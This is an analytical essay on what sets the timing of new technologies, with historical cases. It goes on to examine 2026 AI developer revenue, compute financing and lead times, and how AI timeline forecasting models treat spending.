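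Those promises came after the essential research. Both vaccines use messenger RNA, which instructs the body's cells to make a viral protein. In 2005, Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed how to modify RNA so it provoked less inflammation. By 2017, other researchers had found how to hold the spike protein of a related coronavirus in the shape most useful for a vaccine. Moderna settled on its design two days after the sequence came out and gave a volunteer the first dose in March, months before the purchase agreements.

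Money mainly shortened the trials and manufacturing that followed. Companies ran trials with tens of thousands of people and made doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked, a risk they would rarely take in an ordinary market. Pfizer refused US development funding and still received authorisation a week before Moderna, which had accepted the funding. The prospect of sales may therefore have been enough for a large company, while a small one such as Moderna needed cash.

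HIV shows how much the earlier research mattered. In 1984, the US health secretary hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing within about two years. Governments and donors have since spent billions of dollars looking for one, but no vaccine has been approved, largely because the virus mutates quickly and hides inside the body's cells.

### Television, chance and standards

Television doesn't fit neatly into the table, because its arrival date depends on what counts as television. Paul Nipkow patented a mechanical scanning system in 1884, John Logie Baird demonstrated moving images in London in 1926, and Philo Farnsworth transmitted an electronic image in San Francisco in 1927. The economist Paul Geroski argued that new markets generally begin this way, with inventors offering many designs before buyers know what they want. One design eventually becomes the standard, and luck can influence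 which one and when.

In 1936, the BBC launched its television service with two incompatible systems, Baird's and an electronic one, and dropped Baird's within months. The United States adopted a standard in 1941, just before the war stopped production of television sets. American regulators stopped licensing new stations from 1948 to 1952 while they worked out how to allocate frequencies. They also approved a colour system in 1950 that existing sets could not receive, and replaced it in 1953. These events changed when people could buy a useful set, but not when engineers first made television work. A forecaster who relied on sales would have mistaken a war and a licensing freeze for slow technical progress.

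### Simultaneous invention

Kilby and Noyce invented the integrated circuit separately, within about a year of each other. In 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Supporters of supply-push often cite such cases. If nobody can make something for decades and then several people succeed within months, a missing piece of knowledge has probably just become available to all of them.

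Shared demand can also produce near-simultaneous inventions, because a war or an epidemic may set many people to work on one problem at once. Pfizer and Moderna finished their vaccines at almost the same time because the epidemic led both to start in the same month, and both used methods that were already several years old. The integrated circuit was also invented twice, but demand for it was several years old and the silicon methods were newer, so it is better evidence for supply-push.

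Lists of simultaneous inventions also leave out inventions that only one person made, so they can't show how common simultaneous invention is. And two inventions with the same name may differ in important ways, as Kilby's handmade circuit differed from Noyce's.

Simultaneous invention suggests that individual inventors often affect the date of an invention less than their fame implies. If Kilby had never joined Texas Instruments, someone else would probably have invented the integrated circuit within a year or so. But we can infer little from this about what would have happened if every company had lost interest in smaller electronics.

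### The choice of cases

A set of famous technologies overrepresents successes, as the innovation surveys of the 1960s and 1970s did. It leaves out most inventions that never found a use, because few people remember them. These nine cases can show how demand and knowledge interact, but not how often each is the last to arrive.

Success or failure alone also can't show whether a technology lacked buyers or knowledge. If we assume in hindsight that the knowledge existed wherever someone succeeded and was missing wherever everyone failed, then Alzheimer's research lacks knowledge simply because there is no cure, and no evidence could show otherwise. A fairer test would use what specialists wrote at the time about which problems remained and how they expected to solve them. It would also start with a list of technologies that people wanted in, say, 1960, and follow all of them, including those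 that never arrived.

### When money moved the date

Large spending probably brought forward the atomic bomb, the COVID-19 vaccines, cheap chips and cheap solar panels. In each case, researchers had demonstrated the central idea before most of the money arrived, or very soon afterwards, and engineers had at least one plausible way to finish the job. Demonstrating the idea was not enough for fusion power, because the hydrogen bomb proved that fusion worked without showing how to control it in a power plant.

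Much of the remaining work could proceed in parallel. The Manhattan Project built several kinds of plant at once, and vaccine makers produced doses while their trials were still running. Spending more made the work finish sooner because these buyers were willing to pay for work that might prove useless. Researchers who don't know what causes Alzheimer's can also try several approaches at once, but all of those approaches may be wrong.

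The early buyers also had unusual needs. Missile designers would pay $20 or more for a chip, and satellite operators would pay a thousand times the ordinary price of electricity, because nothing else suited them as well. Their orders supported these technologies while they were too expensive for everyone else. The Picturephone had no such customers, because most people who could afford one were content with an ordinary telephone.

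Even when a technology needed only money, people could badly misjudge how much. The original estimate for the Manhattan Project was about $148 million for work lasting until 1944. By 1946 the project had cost $2.2 billion, almost 15 times as much.

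## Who has paid for AI progress, and what limits spending now?

Governments paid for most early AI research, much as they paid for the first chips. They cut this funding sharply in two periods known as AI winters, one in the 1970s and one that began in the late 1980s. Video gamers, advertisers, donors and venture investors covered much of the cost of later progress. People who buy AI have paid a large share of the cost only since about 2023.

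In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, the two AI developers with the highest sales, earn roughly as much as they spend on compute, but most of the data centres now under construction depend on revenue that investors expect later. The main limit on spending in late 2026 is a shortage of finished data-centre capacity, though there are early signs that money from customers and investors may also fall short.

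### The AI winters

In 1966, a committee of US government advisers known as ALPAC reviewed about a decade of research on machine translation, which had cost some $20 million. It found that machines were slower and less accurate than human translators and about twice as expensive, and that there was no shortage of human translators. American funding for the field nearly stopped. In Britain, the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for the Science Research Council in 1973. He concluded that methods for solving toy problems failed on realistic ones because the number of possibilities to search grew too fast. Britain then stopped funding AI at most universities. The US Defense Department was cutting back too, partly because Congress had told it in 1969 to pay only for research with a direct military purpose.

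Congress's instruction is the clearest case of failed demand, since it would have reduced researchers' funding however well their programs worked. The ALPAC and Lighthill reports mostly described a lack of technical opportunity. Government agencies still wanted Russian documents translated, but nobody knew how to build a machine that translated them well.

The second winter followed a commercial boom in expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists. One that configured computer orders saved the Digital Equipment Corporation tens of millions of dollars. But demand did fall this time, largely because many expert systems disappointed customers by being expensive to update and failing on cases that their rules did not cover. The market for Lisp machines, expensive computers designed to run AI programs, collapsed in 1987 because ordinary workstations could by then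 do the same work.

A funding cut delays a capability only if the money would have bought what was missing. In 1986, researchers popularised backpropagation, the method still used to train neural networks (programs that learn from examples by adjusting many numerical connections). By 1989, a group at Bell Labs was using it to read handwritten digits. So when the second AI winter began, researchers had one of the central ideas of modern AI but lacked the computing power to exploit it. At a doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip grew about 2,000-fold between 1990 and 2012, and no plausible AI budget could have closed that gap early. More money might still have helped somewhat, because few people worked on neural networks in the 1990s and a larger field could have found better training methods sooner.

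### Chips built for video games

The computing power that neural networks needed came from the video game industry, which was not trying to build AI. A computer draws a game by performing similar calculations for millions of pixels, and companies such as Nvidia developed graphics processing units (GPUs) to do many of these calculations at once. Training a neural network also consists mostly of simple calculations that can run in parallel. In 2007, Nvidia released CUDA, software that let scientists and engineers use its GPUs for other work. Two years later, researchers at Stanford reported that a GPU could train some neural networks up to 70 times faster than an ordinary processor.

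In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto trained a neural network called AlexNet in five or six days on two gaming cards that sold for about $500 each. In a contest to identify objects in photographs, AlexNet had an error rate of 15.3 percent, while the next best entry had 26.2 percent. Like the cards, most of the training images had been made for other purposes, and people had posted them on the web.

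Nvidia made faster chips because gamers kept paying for them, which was demand-pull for Nvidia but supply-push for AI researchers, whose tools improved for reasons unrelated to demand for AI. A forecaster in 2005 who watched only AI budgets would have had no reason to expect the breakthrough.

AI no longer relies on gamers to fund the development of its chips. Nvidia's data-centre sales first exceeded its gaming sales in 2020, and AI is now the main reason chipmakers are expanding. A slump in demand for AI could therefore slow improvements in AI chips, which it could hardly have done when gamers were paying.

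### Scaling before there was revenue

Between 2018 and 2022, developers trained far larger language models while earning very little from them. In 2017, Google, which earned its money from advertising, had published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its parent company also covered heavy losses at DeepMind, the British AI laboratory Google had bought in 2014, and wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt in 2019.

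OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit funded by donors. It created a profit-making arm in 2019 to pay for more compute, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that year. OpenAI advised investors in this arm to think of their money almost as a donation. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which raised $124 million in its first funding round in 2021, according to preipomedia in *The Breakdown*.

In 2020, OpenAI researchers published "scaling laws" showing that a language model's prediction errors fell smoothly as its size, training data and compute increased. In Dosi's terms, they had found a technological trajectory. A backer could now pay for a larger model with some confidence that it would predict text better, but couldn't tell from the laws which useful abilities the model would gain or what anyone would pay for them.

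OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, three months before it released ChatGPT. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said that the model had cost more than $100 million. OpenAI's revenue for all of 2022 was about $28 million, according to the Epoch AI research group's newsletter *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), so customers can't have paid for GPT-4. Expected demand explains some of the funding, but several founders and donors wanted to build advanced AI, or to make it safer, whether or not it became a good business.

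Wealthy backers could fund models at that price without any sales, but they could not have kept doing so as the cost multiplied. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, around 500 times the minimum cost Altman gave for GPT-4.

### Revenue and compute spending since 2023

The table sets the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic beside their spending on compute, in billions of dollars.

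| Year | Annualized revenue at year end | Revenue during the year | Compute spending during the year | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.1 | 1 or less | About 2 | $0.50 or less |
| 2024 | 6.5 | About 4 | About 8 | $0.50 |
| 2025 | 30 | About 15 | About 23 | $0.65 |
| 2026 | 131 (late November) | About 90 | About 80 | $1.10 |

The year-end figures up to 2025 come from You and Bye, who put the total at $105 billion by August 2026. The latest figure is the sum of $81 billion for Anthropic (Parekh, 2026, in *AI*) and about $50 billion for OpenAI (EconoTimes, *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*, 2026).

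The other columns are rough estimates. The estimates of revenue during 2024 and 2025 assume steady growth between the year-end figures. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025 and that Anthropic's bill was just over 40 percent of OpenAI's in both 2024 and 2025. The 2023 estimate adds Anthropic's $433 million, from Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, to a figure for OpenAI that assumes its spending tripled each year. The 2026 total uses the $50 billion that OpenAI plans to spend and assumes that Anthropic's fourth-quarter bill equals its third-quarter bill of nearly $10 billion.

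OpenAI and Anthropic also count revenue differently. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, gives the example of a customer who pays $100 for AI through a cloud company. Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and list the cloud company's cut as an expense, whereas OpenAI records only its own share of some partner sales. Under Anthropic's method, OpenAI's $50 billion would be about $70 billion, and the latest combined total would be about $150 billion. Anthropic's method also overstates how much compute revenue can cover, because Anthropic can't spend the cloud company's cut.

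The 2026 average combines very different figures for the companies. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports, from the documents for Anthropic's planned share sale, that the company received less than 70 cents in revenue for each dollar it spent on compute in the last quarter of 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. The figure was about $1.70 in the third quarter. OpenAI's 2026 revenue will probably be $35 billion to $40 billion, or 70 to 80 percent of its planned compute spending. Both companies also have to pay for staff and other expenses. Anthropic's total operating expenses in the third quarter were $17.5 billion, slightly more than its revenue of $17.0 billion.

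Investors have therefore been paying for a shrinking share of the compute that these companies use. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still had $131 billion of it, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Even unspent, the money affects how much Anthropic can build, because suppliers are more willing to sign long contracts with a company that has large reserves.

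Future compute depends far more on expectations. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all on compute and infrastructure. That is 11 times its current annualized revenue. OpenAI's commitments are about $750 billion, according to Parekh. Some of these contracts may never take effect. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculates in *Anthropic, Amended* that $213.8 billion of Anthropic's total depends on other companies' financing, facilities or approvals, or comes with a right to cancel.

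The amounts due soon are much closer to what customers already pay. Cape Fear Advisors expect about $50 billion of Anthropic's longer-term commitments, including the conditional ones, to fall in the year to September 2027. Two short-notice contracts with SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, could add up to $37 billion. Together these would slightly exceed Anthropic's present annualized revenue, so even if Anthropic stopped growing, it could pay for most of the next year's capacity, though not for the capacity planned after that.

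The large cloud companies that build most of the data centres depend on expectations too. Their capital spending rose from $97 billion in 2020 to $777 billion in 2026, according to Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. You and Bye cite an estimate that the generative AI market earns almost $200 billion a year. Cloud companies will use the equipment for several years, and some of it serves advertising or ordinary computing, so they don't need to earn $777 billion from AI in 2026. Even so, most of this construction makes sense only if AI revenue keeps growing. The companies have paid for it mainly with cash from their older businesses, including online advertising, shopping and office software.

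### Customers and rationed capacity

For most of 2026, AI developers have had too few chips to meet demand, so a lack of customers has not been the limit. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that developers restricted how much customers could use their products in the spring, and that even record capital spending was not buying enough compute to meet demand. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that rapid growth had greatly increased the company's need for computing power. By then, hourly GPU rental prices had risen about 30 percent since the start of the year.

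Usage limits alone are weak evidence of unmet demand. A subscriber who pays a fixed monthly fee has no financial reason to stop before reaching the limit, and might use the product much less if each request cost money. The rise in rental prices is better evidence, because the companies renting those chips expected to earn enough from them to justify the higher price. Anthropic's business customers also pay largely by use, and by September 2026, those who had already been customers a year earlier were spending about nine times as much.

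More recent figures are less clear. Anthropic's revenue grew 47 percent in the third quarter, after growing 144 percent in the second, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. That is odd for a company that can't meet demand, unless it fears losing customers to cheaper rivals. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue did not grow in October and November and that its quarterly performance was nearly 20 percent below its own projections. A shortage of compute, stronger competition or weaker demand could each explain two flat months. Showing that customer demand had become the main limit would take a longer period of flat revenue and falling compute rental prices.

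Customers can also cut their spending much faster than developers can. Anthropic must pay for much of its reserved compute whether or not it uses it, while its customers can leave at any time (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Revenue may also help predict new capabilities, but it matters here as a source of money that can fall while developers still owe for compute.

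### How expected demand becomes construction money

In November 2025, when its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion, Anthropic announced that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind this plan, about $34.5 billion for chips and $15.2 billion for the buildings to house them. Lenders agreed to provide much of this debt before Anthropic's revenue jumped in 2026.

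The chip financing starts with a lease in which Anthropic promised to rent more than one gigawatt of Google's AI chips, called TPUs, for five years. The industry often measures computing capacity by the electricity it uses, and a gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The lease gives lenders a schedule of payments they can value, rather than only a hope that customers will buy AI.

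A company that exists only for this deal then borrows the money, buys the racks of chips and leases them to Anthropic, so Anthropic did not need to have $35 billion in cash. Anthropic's rent pays the interest and repays the loans, and if it stops paying, the lenders have a claim on the racks. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, so the debt never far exceeds the equipment that backs it.

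Lenders still had to worry that Anthropic, a young company, might not keep up its payments for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the chip systems, therefore guaranteed $30 billion of the debt. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold. It must then cover what the protected lenders are still owed, up to a reported $29 billion.

The interest rates give some idea of what this guarantee was worth. Lenders charged 5.75 percent on $24 billion of guaranteed debt and 8.5 percent on the $4.5 billion without a guarantee. The difference of 2.75 percentage points comes to $660 million a year on $24 billion. Epoch AI treats the difference as an upper limit on the guarantee's value, because the guaranteed lenders are also repaid first.

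The data centres are financed in a similar way. At Lake Mariner in New York, the developer TeraWulf supplied the site and the electricity connection, and its project companies borrowed $3.2 billion at 7.75 percent to build the data centre buildings. Fluidstack, a cloud company, will rent them for ten years and supply the capacity to Anthropic. Google guarantees part of the rent and received rights to buy TeraWulf shares in return. Four other sites have comparable deals, which let several developers build at the same time.

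Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. The evidence is good, since lenders provided more than five times Anthropic's annual sales, and some accepted the risk without Broadcom's protection. But Anthropic is a favourable case, because few borrowers can expect their revenue to multiply within months. The collateral is also risky. Used AI chips are valuable while chips are scarce, but if demand for AI collapsed, Anthropic might stop paying just as the racks lost their value.

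Suppliers can't guarantee unlimited amounts either. Broadcom and its financial partners want to support more than 20 gigawatts of capacity by 2028. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion, so 20 gigawatts would cost about $760 billion, almost as much as the biggest cloud companies are spending in total in 2026. If many AI developers failed at once, the same few guarantors would have to pay for all of them.

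The cloud companies are also running out of spare cash. In July, The Next Web (2026) cited an Epoch AI estimate that their capital spending was growing about 70 percent a year and their operating cash flow 23 percent. At those rates, spending would exceed cash flow around the third quarter. Amazon had $1.2 billion left after investment in the year to March 2026, down from about $26 billion a year earlier. A company in this position can keep building for some time, but only by borrowing, selling shares or using its savings.

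Capital has become somewhat harder to raise since AI shares fell in the autumn. In late October, Tully reported that Anthropic's first public share sale might raise $100 billion. By 17 November, the terms in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) implied $56 billion to $63 billion. EconoTimes reported that OpenAI was seeking no more than $20 billion, less than it had planned in September. These sums are still enormous, and Anthropic has enough cash to wait, so investors seem to be growing more cautious, but money is still available.

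### Lead times and the predicted slowdown

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion, about half its compute bill, on short-term contracts that cost significantly more than its multi-year ones. A company short of money would not pay that premium. Anthropic had the customers and the cash, but the capacity it had ordered was not ready.

That delay, called the lead time, is longer for larger projects. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 how long each kind of expansion takes.

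| Main task | Developer's investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | Half a year |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

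Some projects go much faster. xAI finished its first Colossus data centre in Memphis in 122 days.

Epoch AI predicted from these estimates that the growth of compute would soon slow. It argued that investors would not risk a thousandfold expansion at once, so they would pay for a smaller one, wait to see what it earned and then decide on the next. Each tenfold increase in scale would add about a year to the lead time. OpenAI's compute had been growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but Epoch AI expected longer lead times to delay it until about 2035.

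Spending has so far accelerated instead. Epoch AI put OpenAI's compute spending at roughly $13 billion in mid-2025. Growth of 2.2-fold would have raised it to about $29 billion a year later, but OpenAI plans to spend $50 billion in 2026, which is still $38 billion after adjusting for a 30 percent rise in rental prices. Anthropic's spending has been growing about fourfold a year.

The prediction probably failed in the short run because investors did not wait. Revenue from coding products rose so quickly that investors could see returns within months, and developers signed contracts for several later steps before the first was complete. But the forecast extended to 2035, so one year is a limited test. Epoch AI also expected that developers could protect their training runs for a year or two by giving them a larger share of compute, so a compute shortage might reduce experiments first.

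Long lead times also force developers to guess at demand. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's CFO Reveals the Compute Gamble That Could Sink Any AI Company* (2026), Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, said that small changes in weekly or monthly growth lead to a very wide range of outcomes one to two years ahead. For example, revenue that grows 10 percent a month increases almost tenfold in two years, while 15 percent monthly growth increases it nearly 29-fold. A developer that orders compute for the slower growth but gets the faster will have to ration its products, and one that makes the opposite mistake may go bankrupt.

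The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, down from about sixfold in 2023. Growth may be slowing further, but the evidence is not statistically significant. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, the number of Google chips that Broadcom shipped rose by about 65 percent, and their combined computing power doubled because more of them were powerful models. In 2025, output depended mainly on how fast suppliers could expand high-speed memory and advanced packaging, which joins chips and memory, rather than on the processors themselves.

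### The leading labs' share of world compute

Developers can increase their compute faster than chip output grows by taking a larger share of that output. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together used only about 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute. Even with xAI and the leading AI groups at Google and Meta, the total was probably under half. The rest ran smaller developers' models, recommendation systems for social media and advertising, and many other applications.

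OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025, while the world's tripled. Epoch AI calculates that if those growth rates continued, two developers growing as fast as OpenAI, with a combined 20 percent of the world's computing power, would double their share in about two and a half years and reach 80 percent within five. If the world's computing power grew only 2.5-fold a year, they would have all of it in less than three and a half years.

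In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, equivalent to about 300,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and part of a second data centre, for up to $15 billion a year. The deal gave Anthropic more compute within months but did not increase the world's supply of chips. Similarly, a surge in AI revenue at first only raises prices and determines who gets the existing supply, because new supply takes a year or more to arrive. The same thing happened with solar panels from 2005 to 2007, when manufacturers ran short of silicon.

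This matters for the threshold model because a forecaster who extends OpenAI's fourfold growth assumes that OpenAI can keep taking a larger share of the world's compute. Once the leading developers use most of that compute, their growth has to fall towards the growth rate of total supply. Epoch AI estimates that to keep growth at fourfold, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. The world economy could not support that for long unless AI made it grow much faster.

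Financial analysts expect the cloud companies to spend about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then stay near that level until 2030, according to forecasts collected by Vanguard. The computing power that a dollar buys in AI chips has been growing about 30 percent a year, so on these forecasts the amount of new capacity would grow about 1.8-fold in 2027 and 1.4-fold in 2028. However, analysts' recent forecasts have been much too low. In January 2026 they expected about $485 billion of AI capital spending for the year, and by July they expected $730 billion.

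## How do AI timeline models represent spending and revenue?

AI timeline models, which estimate when AI will reach a given level of ability, treat spending in two main ways. In the simpler models, the modeller sets the growth rate of spending or compute in advance. In the others, spending responds to improvements in AI. None of the six models discussed here includes AI developers' revenue as a separate quantity, so none can show directly what would happen if customers stopped paying.

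The most influential preset spending path has been fairly accurate so far, and the model that used it was wrong mainly about algorithmic progress. Models in which spending responds to AI can show how better AI might fund its own improvement, but the most complete of them implies that the world should immediately invest a fifth of its output in AI. Economists have also worked out how strong the economic feedback loop must be for progress to keep accelerating, though nobody has yet measured its strength well.

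### Cotra's spending curve

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra of the foundation Open Philanthropy published a forecast based on "biological anchors". She estimated the compute needed to train a transformative AI from biological quantities, such as the computation a human brain performs. She then assumed paths for spending, the price of compute and algorithmic progress, and calculated when developers could afford a large enough training run. Her forecast is a version of the threshold model in which each input has its own growth rate.

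Cotra's "willingness to spend" is the cost of the most expensive single training run. She expected it to reach $1 billion in 2025. In her best-guess version, according to Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), it then doubles every two and a half years until it reaches a ceiling of 1 percent of US GDP. At that pace, it would not reach the ceiling until the 2040s. After that, according to the report, it grows only as fast as the economy, at 3 percent a year. Cotra based the ceiling on past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project.

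The cost of the largest runs has stayed fairly close to this curve. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in 2025, cost about $400 million to train. But final training runs use only a small part of a developer's compute. OpenAI plans to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, which is 50 times Cotra's figure for a single run in 2025. That is still only about a sixth of 1 percent of US GDP, too little to test her ceiling.

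Other forecasters did much worse at predicting spending. Hadshar compared Cotra's inputs with predictions from a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, whose participants included 80 superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records. The superforecasters' median prediction for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million. OpenAI finished training GPT-4, which probably cost more than that, during the tournament. Their predictions for 2050 implied that spending on the most expensive run would take more than eight years to double. With the superforecasters' figures for spending, chip prices and algorithms, Cotra's model gives a 35 percent chance that the compute for transformative AI will be affordable by 2070, compared with about 46 percent by 2050 with her own figures.

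Cotra's larger mistake was underestimating algorithmic progress. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), an article on the blog Astral Codex Ten, checks her forecast and Davidson's against data from Epoch AI. Both forecasters were close on spending and the price of compute, but they expected algorithms to become about 30 percent more efficient each year, and efficiency actually tripled each year. As a result, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the forecast 3.6-fold. The article finds that correcting the estimate of algorithmic progress alone would have removed most of the roughly 20-year error in Cotra's predicted date.

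This result may understate the importance of money. Cotra treated spending and algorithmic progress as independent, but developers also pay for the researchers and experiments that improve algorithms. If rising budgets caused some of the unexpected progress, her model would count it only as better algorithms, and could miss much of the effect of spending even if its forecast of training spending was right.

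### A range of spending paths

In 2023, Epoch AI published the Direct Approach, which has a similar structure but uses scaling laws to estimate the required compute. This is the compute a model would need to write text, as long as a scientific paper, that human judges could not easily distinguish from an expert's. Epoch AI ran many simulations with different growth rates and ceilings for spending, whereas Cotra had used one best-guess path.

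The simulations start with a $61 million training run in 2023. Spending then grows by 146 to 246 percent a year (an 80 percent confidence interval) and slows as it approaches a ceiling. The range for the ceiling runs from 0.0137 to 1.46 percent of world output, or about $16 billion to $1.7 trillion at the starting level of output. The formula is

spending = L · (1 − e^(−v/L))

where L is the ceiling and v is what spending would be without one. If the trend and the ceiling are both $100 billion, for example, the developer spends $63 billion.

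Spending projections depend heavily on which past training runs they use. Epoch AI first assumed that spending would grow by 34 to 91 percent a year, based on the very largest runs. In October 2023 it switched to the trend for all significant runs, which was much steeper. The largest run in 2030 would cost about $2 billion at the midpoint of the older range, compared with about $120 billion at the midpoint of the newer one before any adjustment for the ceiling. Both ranges came from data on what developers had spent, and a difference this large could move a forecast by years.

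With the newer range, the model gave a 57 percent chance of transformative AI by 2030 and a median date of 2029. Epoch AI did not present this as its overall view, and it warned that such models can overstate the chance of very late dates because they leave out the economic processes behind the trends. For example, if AI were close to doing most human work, investors would have a strong reason to spend more, but simulated spending would not rise in response.

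### Compute growth as an input

Two newer models include AI's own contribution to AI research but still take the growth of compute as given. The AI Futures Model, published in December 2025 by a group that included the forecasters behind the *AI 2027* scenario, estimates when AI will be able to replace a developer's entire coding staff and then its researchers. It starts from the trend in time horizons and calculates how much automation speeds up algorithmic progress. The number of human researchers and the amount of compute follow preset paths, and their growth slows as developers run into limits on chips, investment, recruitment and energy.

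Thomas Kwa built a simpler version with eight parameters instead of 33. He describes it in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). METR is a research organisation that measures AI capabilities. Its central equation gives the yearly improvement in software efficiency, S:

improvement in S = (L / (1 − f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1−β)

Here L is the number of human researchers, C is compute and f is the fraction of research tasks that AI can do. When AI can do three-quarters of the tasks, people concentrate on the remaining quarter, so each of those tasks gets four times as many people. The exponents α and ζ set how much people and compute contribute, and β sets how quickly further improvements become harder. f rises along an S-shaped curve towards one as the effective compute of the best AI, C · S, increases.

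At the midpoints of Kwa's ranges, α is about 0.21 and ζ about 0.69. Doubling compute therefore raises research output by about 61 percent, while doubling the number of researchers raises it by about 16 percent. Kwa doesn't model where the money for compute comes from. He assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, and that its growth then slows gradually from twofold a year in 2030 to 1.25-fold in 2058.

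His median date for AI that can do 99 percent of AI research and development is 2032. In that year, compute grows slightly less than twofold, slower than in 2026, even though AI has become far more valuable to its developers. Even if AI companies went bankrupt in 2027, compute in the model would still grow 2.6-fold in 2028. METR acknowledges in its post that both models leave out effects on the wider economy.

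Kwa tested how much his result depends on the parameters and found that the difficulty of further software improvements and the speed of automation mattered most. But he used a single path for compute growth, so the test doesn't show how much a change in spending would affect the result.

### Davidson's "wake-up"

Davidson's 2023 model was an early attempt to let spending respond to AI. He asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could do all of them. His best guess was that the more capable AI would require 10,000 times as much effective compute. The model's median estimate for the transition was three years, according to a summary from Open Philanthropy.

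Spending in Davidson's model depends on what governments, companies and investors believe about AI. Davidson expected them to "wake up" to the possibility that AI could add tens of trillions of dollars a year to the economy, perhaps after seeing impressive demonstrations. In the simulation, this happens when AI can automate about 6 percent of cognitive work. Investment then grows as quickly as practical limits allow.

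Davidson thought chip production would be the main limit once this happened. To estimate how fast it could expand, he looked at the revenue of the chipmaker TSMC, the time needed to build a chip factory, and the output of munitions during the Second World War, which mostly grew 20 to 45 percent a year. He settled on 22 percent a year for chips. He also expected the share of existing chips that developers could use for their largest training run to grow 75 percent a year at first. Together, these make spending on the largest run grow 97 percent a year, falling to 22 percent once the share can rise no further. These are continuous growth rates, so 97 percent means multiplying by about 2.6 each year. He called his estimates "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data".

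If compute per dollar also kept improving by 25 percent a year and algorithms by 31 percent, the rates Davidson discusses, developers would take about six years to increase effective compute 10,000-fold. The median in his full model is about three years because AI does more and more of the research. Higher spending therefore explains only part of the rapid progress in his forecast.

His estimate of 22 percent a year for chips now looks low for AI, though perhaps not for computing as a whole. He said he would be surprised by growth above 40 percent a year, compounded continuously, which would multiply spending by about 1.5 each year. The computing power of AI chips sold has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, while the computing power each dollar buys has grown about 30 percent a year. This implies that spending, measured at constant prices, has nearly doubled each year. Some of this growth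 came from chipmakers switching from other products to AI chips, which they can't do indefinitely, and his estimate was meant to cover all chips.

In 2025, John Crox updated Davidson's model with newer estimates of compute growth, algorithmic progress and current AI abilities. Updating only the two growth rates moved the model's date for full automation from about 2040 to late 2034. Adding the higher estimate of current abilities moved it to around 2030.

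### GATE and the $20 trillion investment

Epoch AI went further in 2025 with GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous), a model of the whole world economy. *GATE* (2025), the technical paper, describes a loop. Investment pays for chips and for research that makes hardware and software more efficient. The resulting effective compute lets AI do more tasks and supports more "digital workers". These workers increase output, part of which pays for more investment.

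The cost of a unit of effective compute is 1 / (H · S), where H is the computing power a dollar buys and S is the efficiency of the software. If H doubles and S triples, a dollar buys six times as much effective compute. Hardware and software both improve faster when research spending rises, but each improvement may make the next one harder. Unlike better hardware, which helps only with new purchases, better software also makes existing chips more productive.

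The model's user must supply many assumptions, including how much effective compute it would take to automate every task, how easily AI can replace people in each task, and how quickly research becomes harder. The model then calculates investment, automation, wages and economic growth. Investment is what an imaginary planner would choose if they controlled the world's resources and wanted to maximize people's consumption over time, with less weight on the distant future.

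With the default settings, this planner immediately spends 20 percent of world output on AI development, nearly $20 trillion a year. Epoch AI's accompanying article, *GATE* (2025), calls this unrealistic. The large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 is $777 billion, about 4 percent of that amount, and only some of it is for AI.

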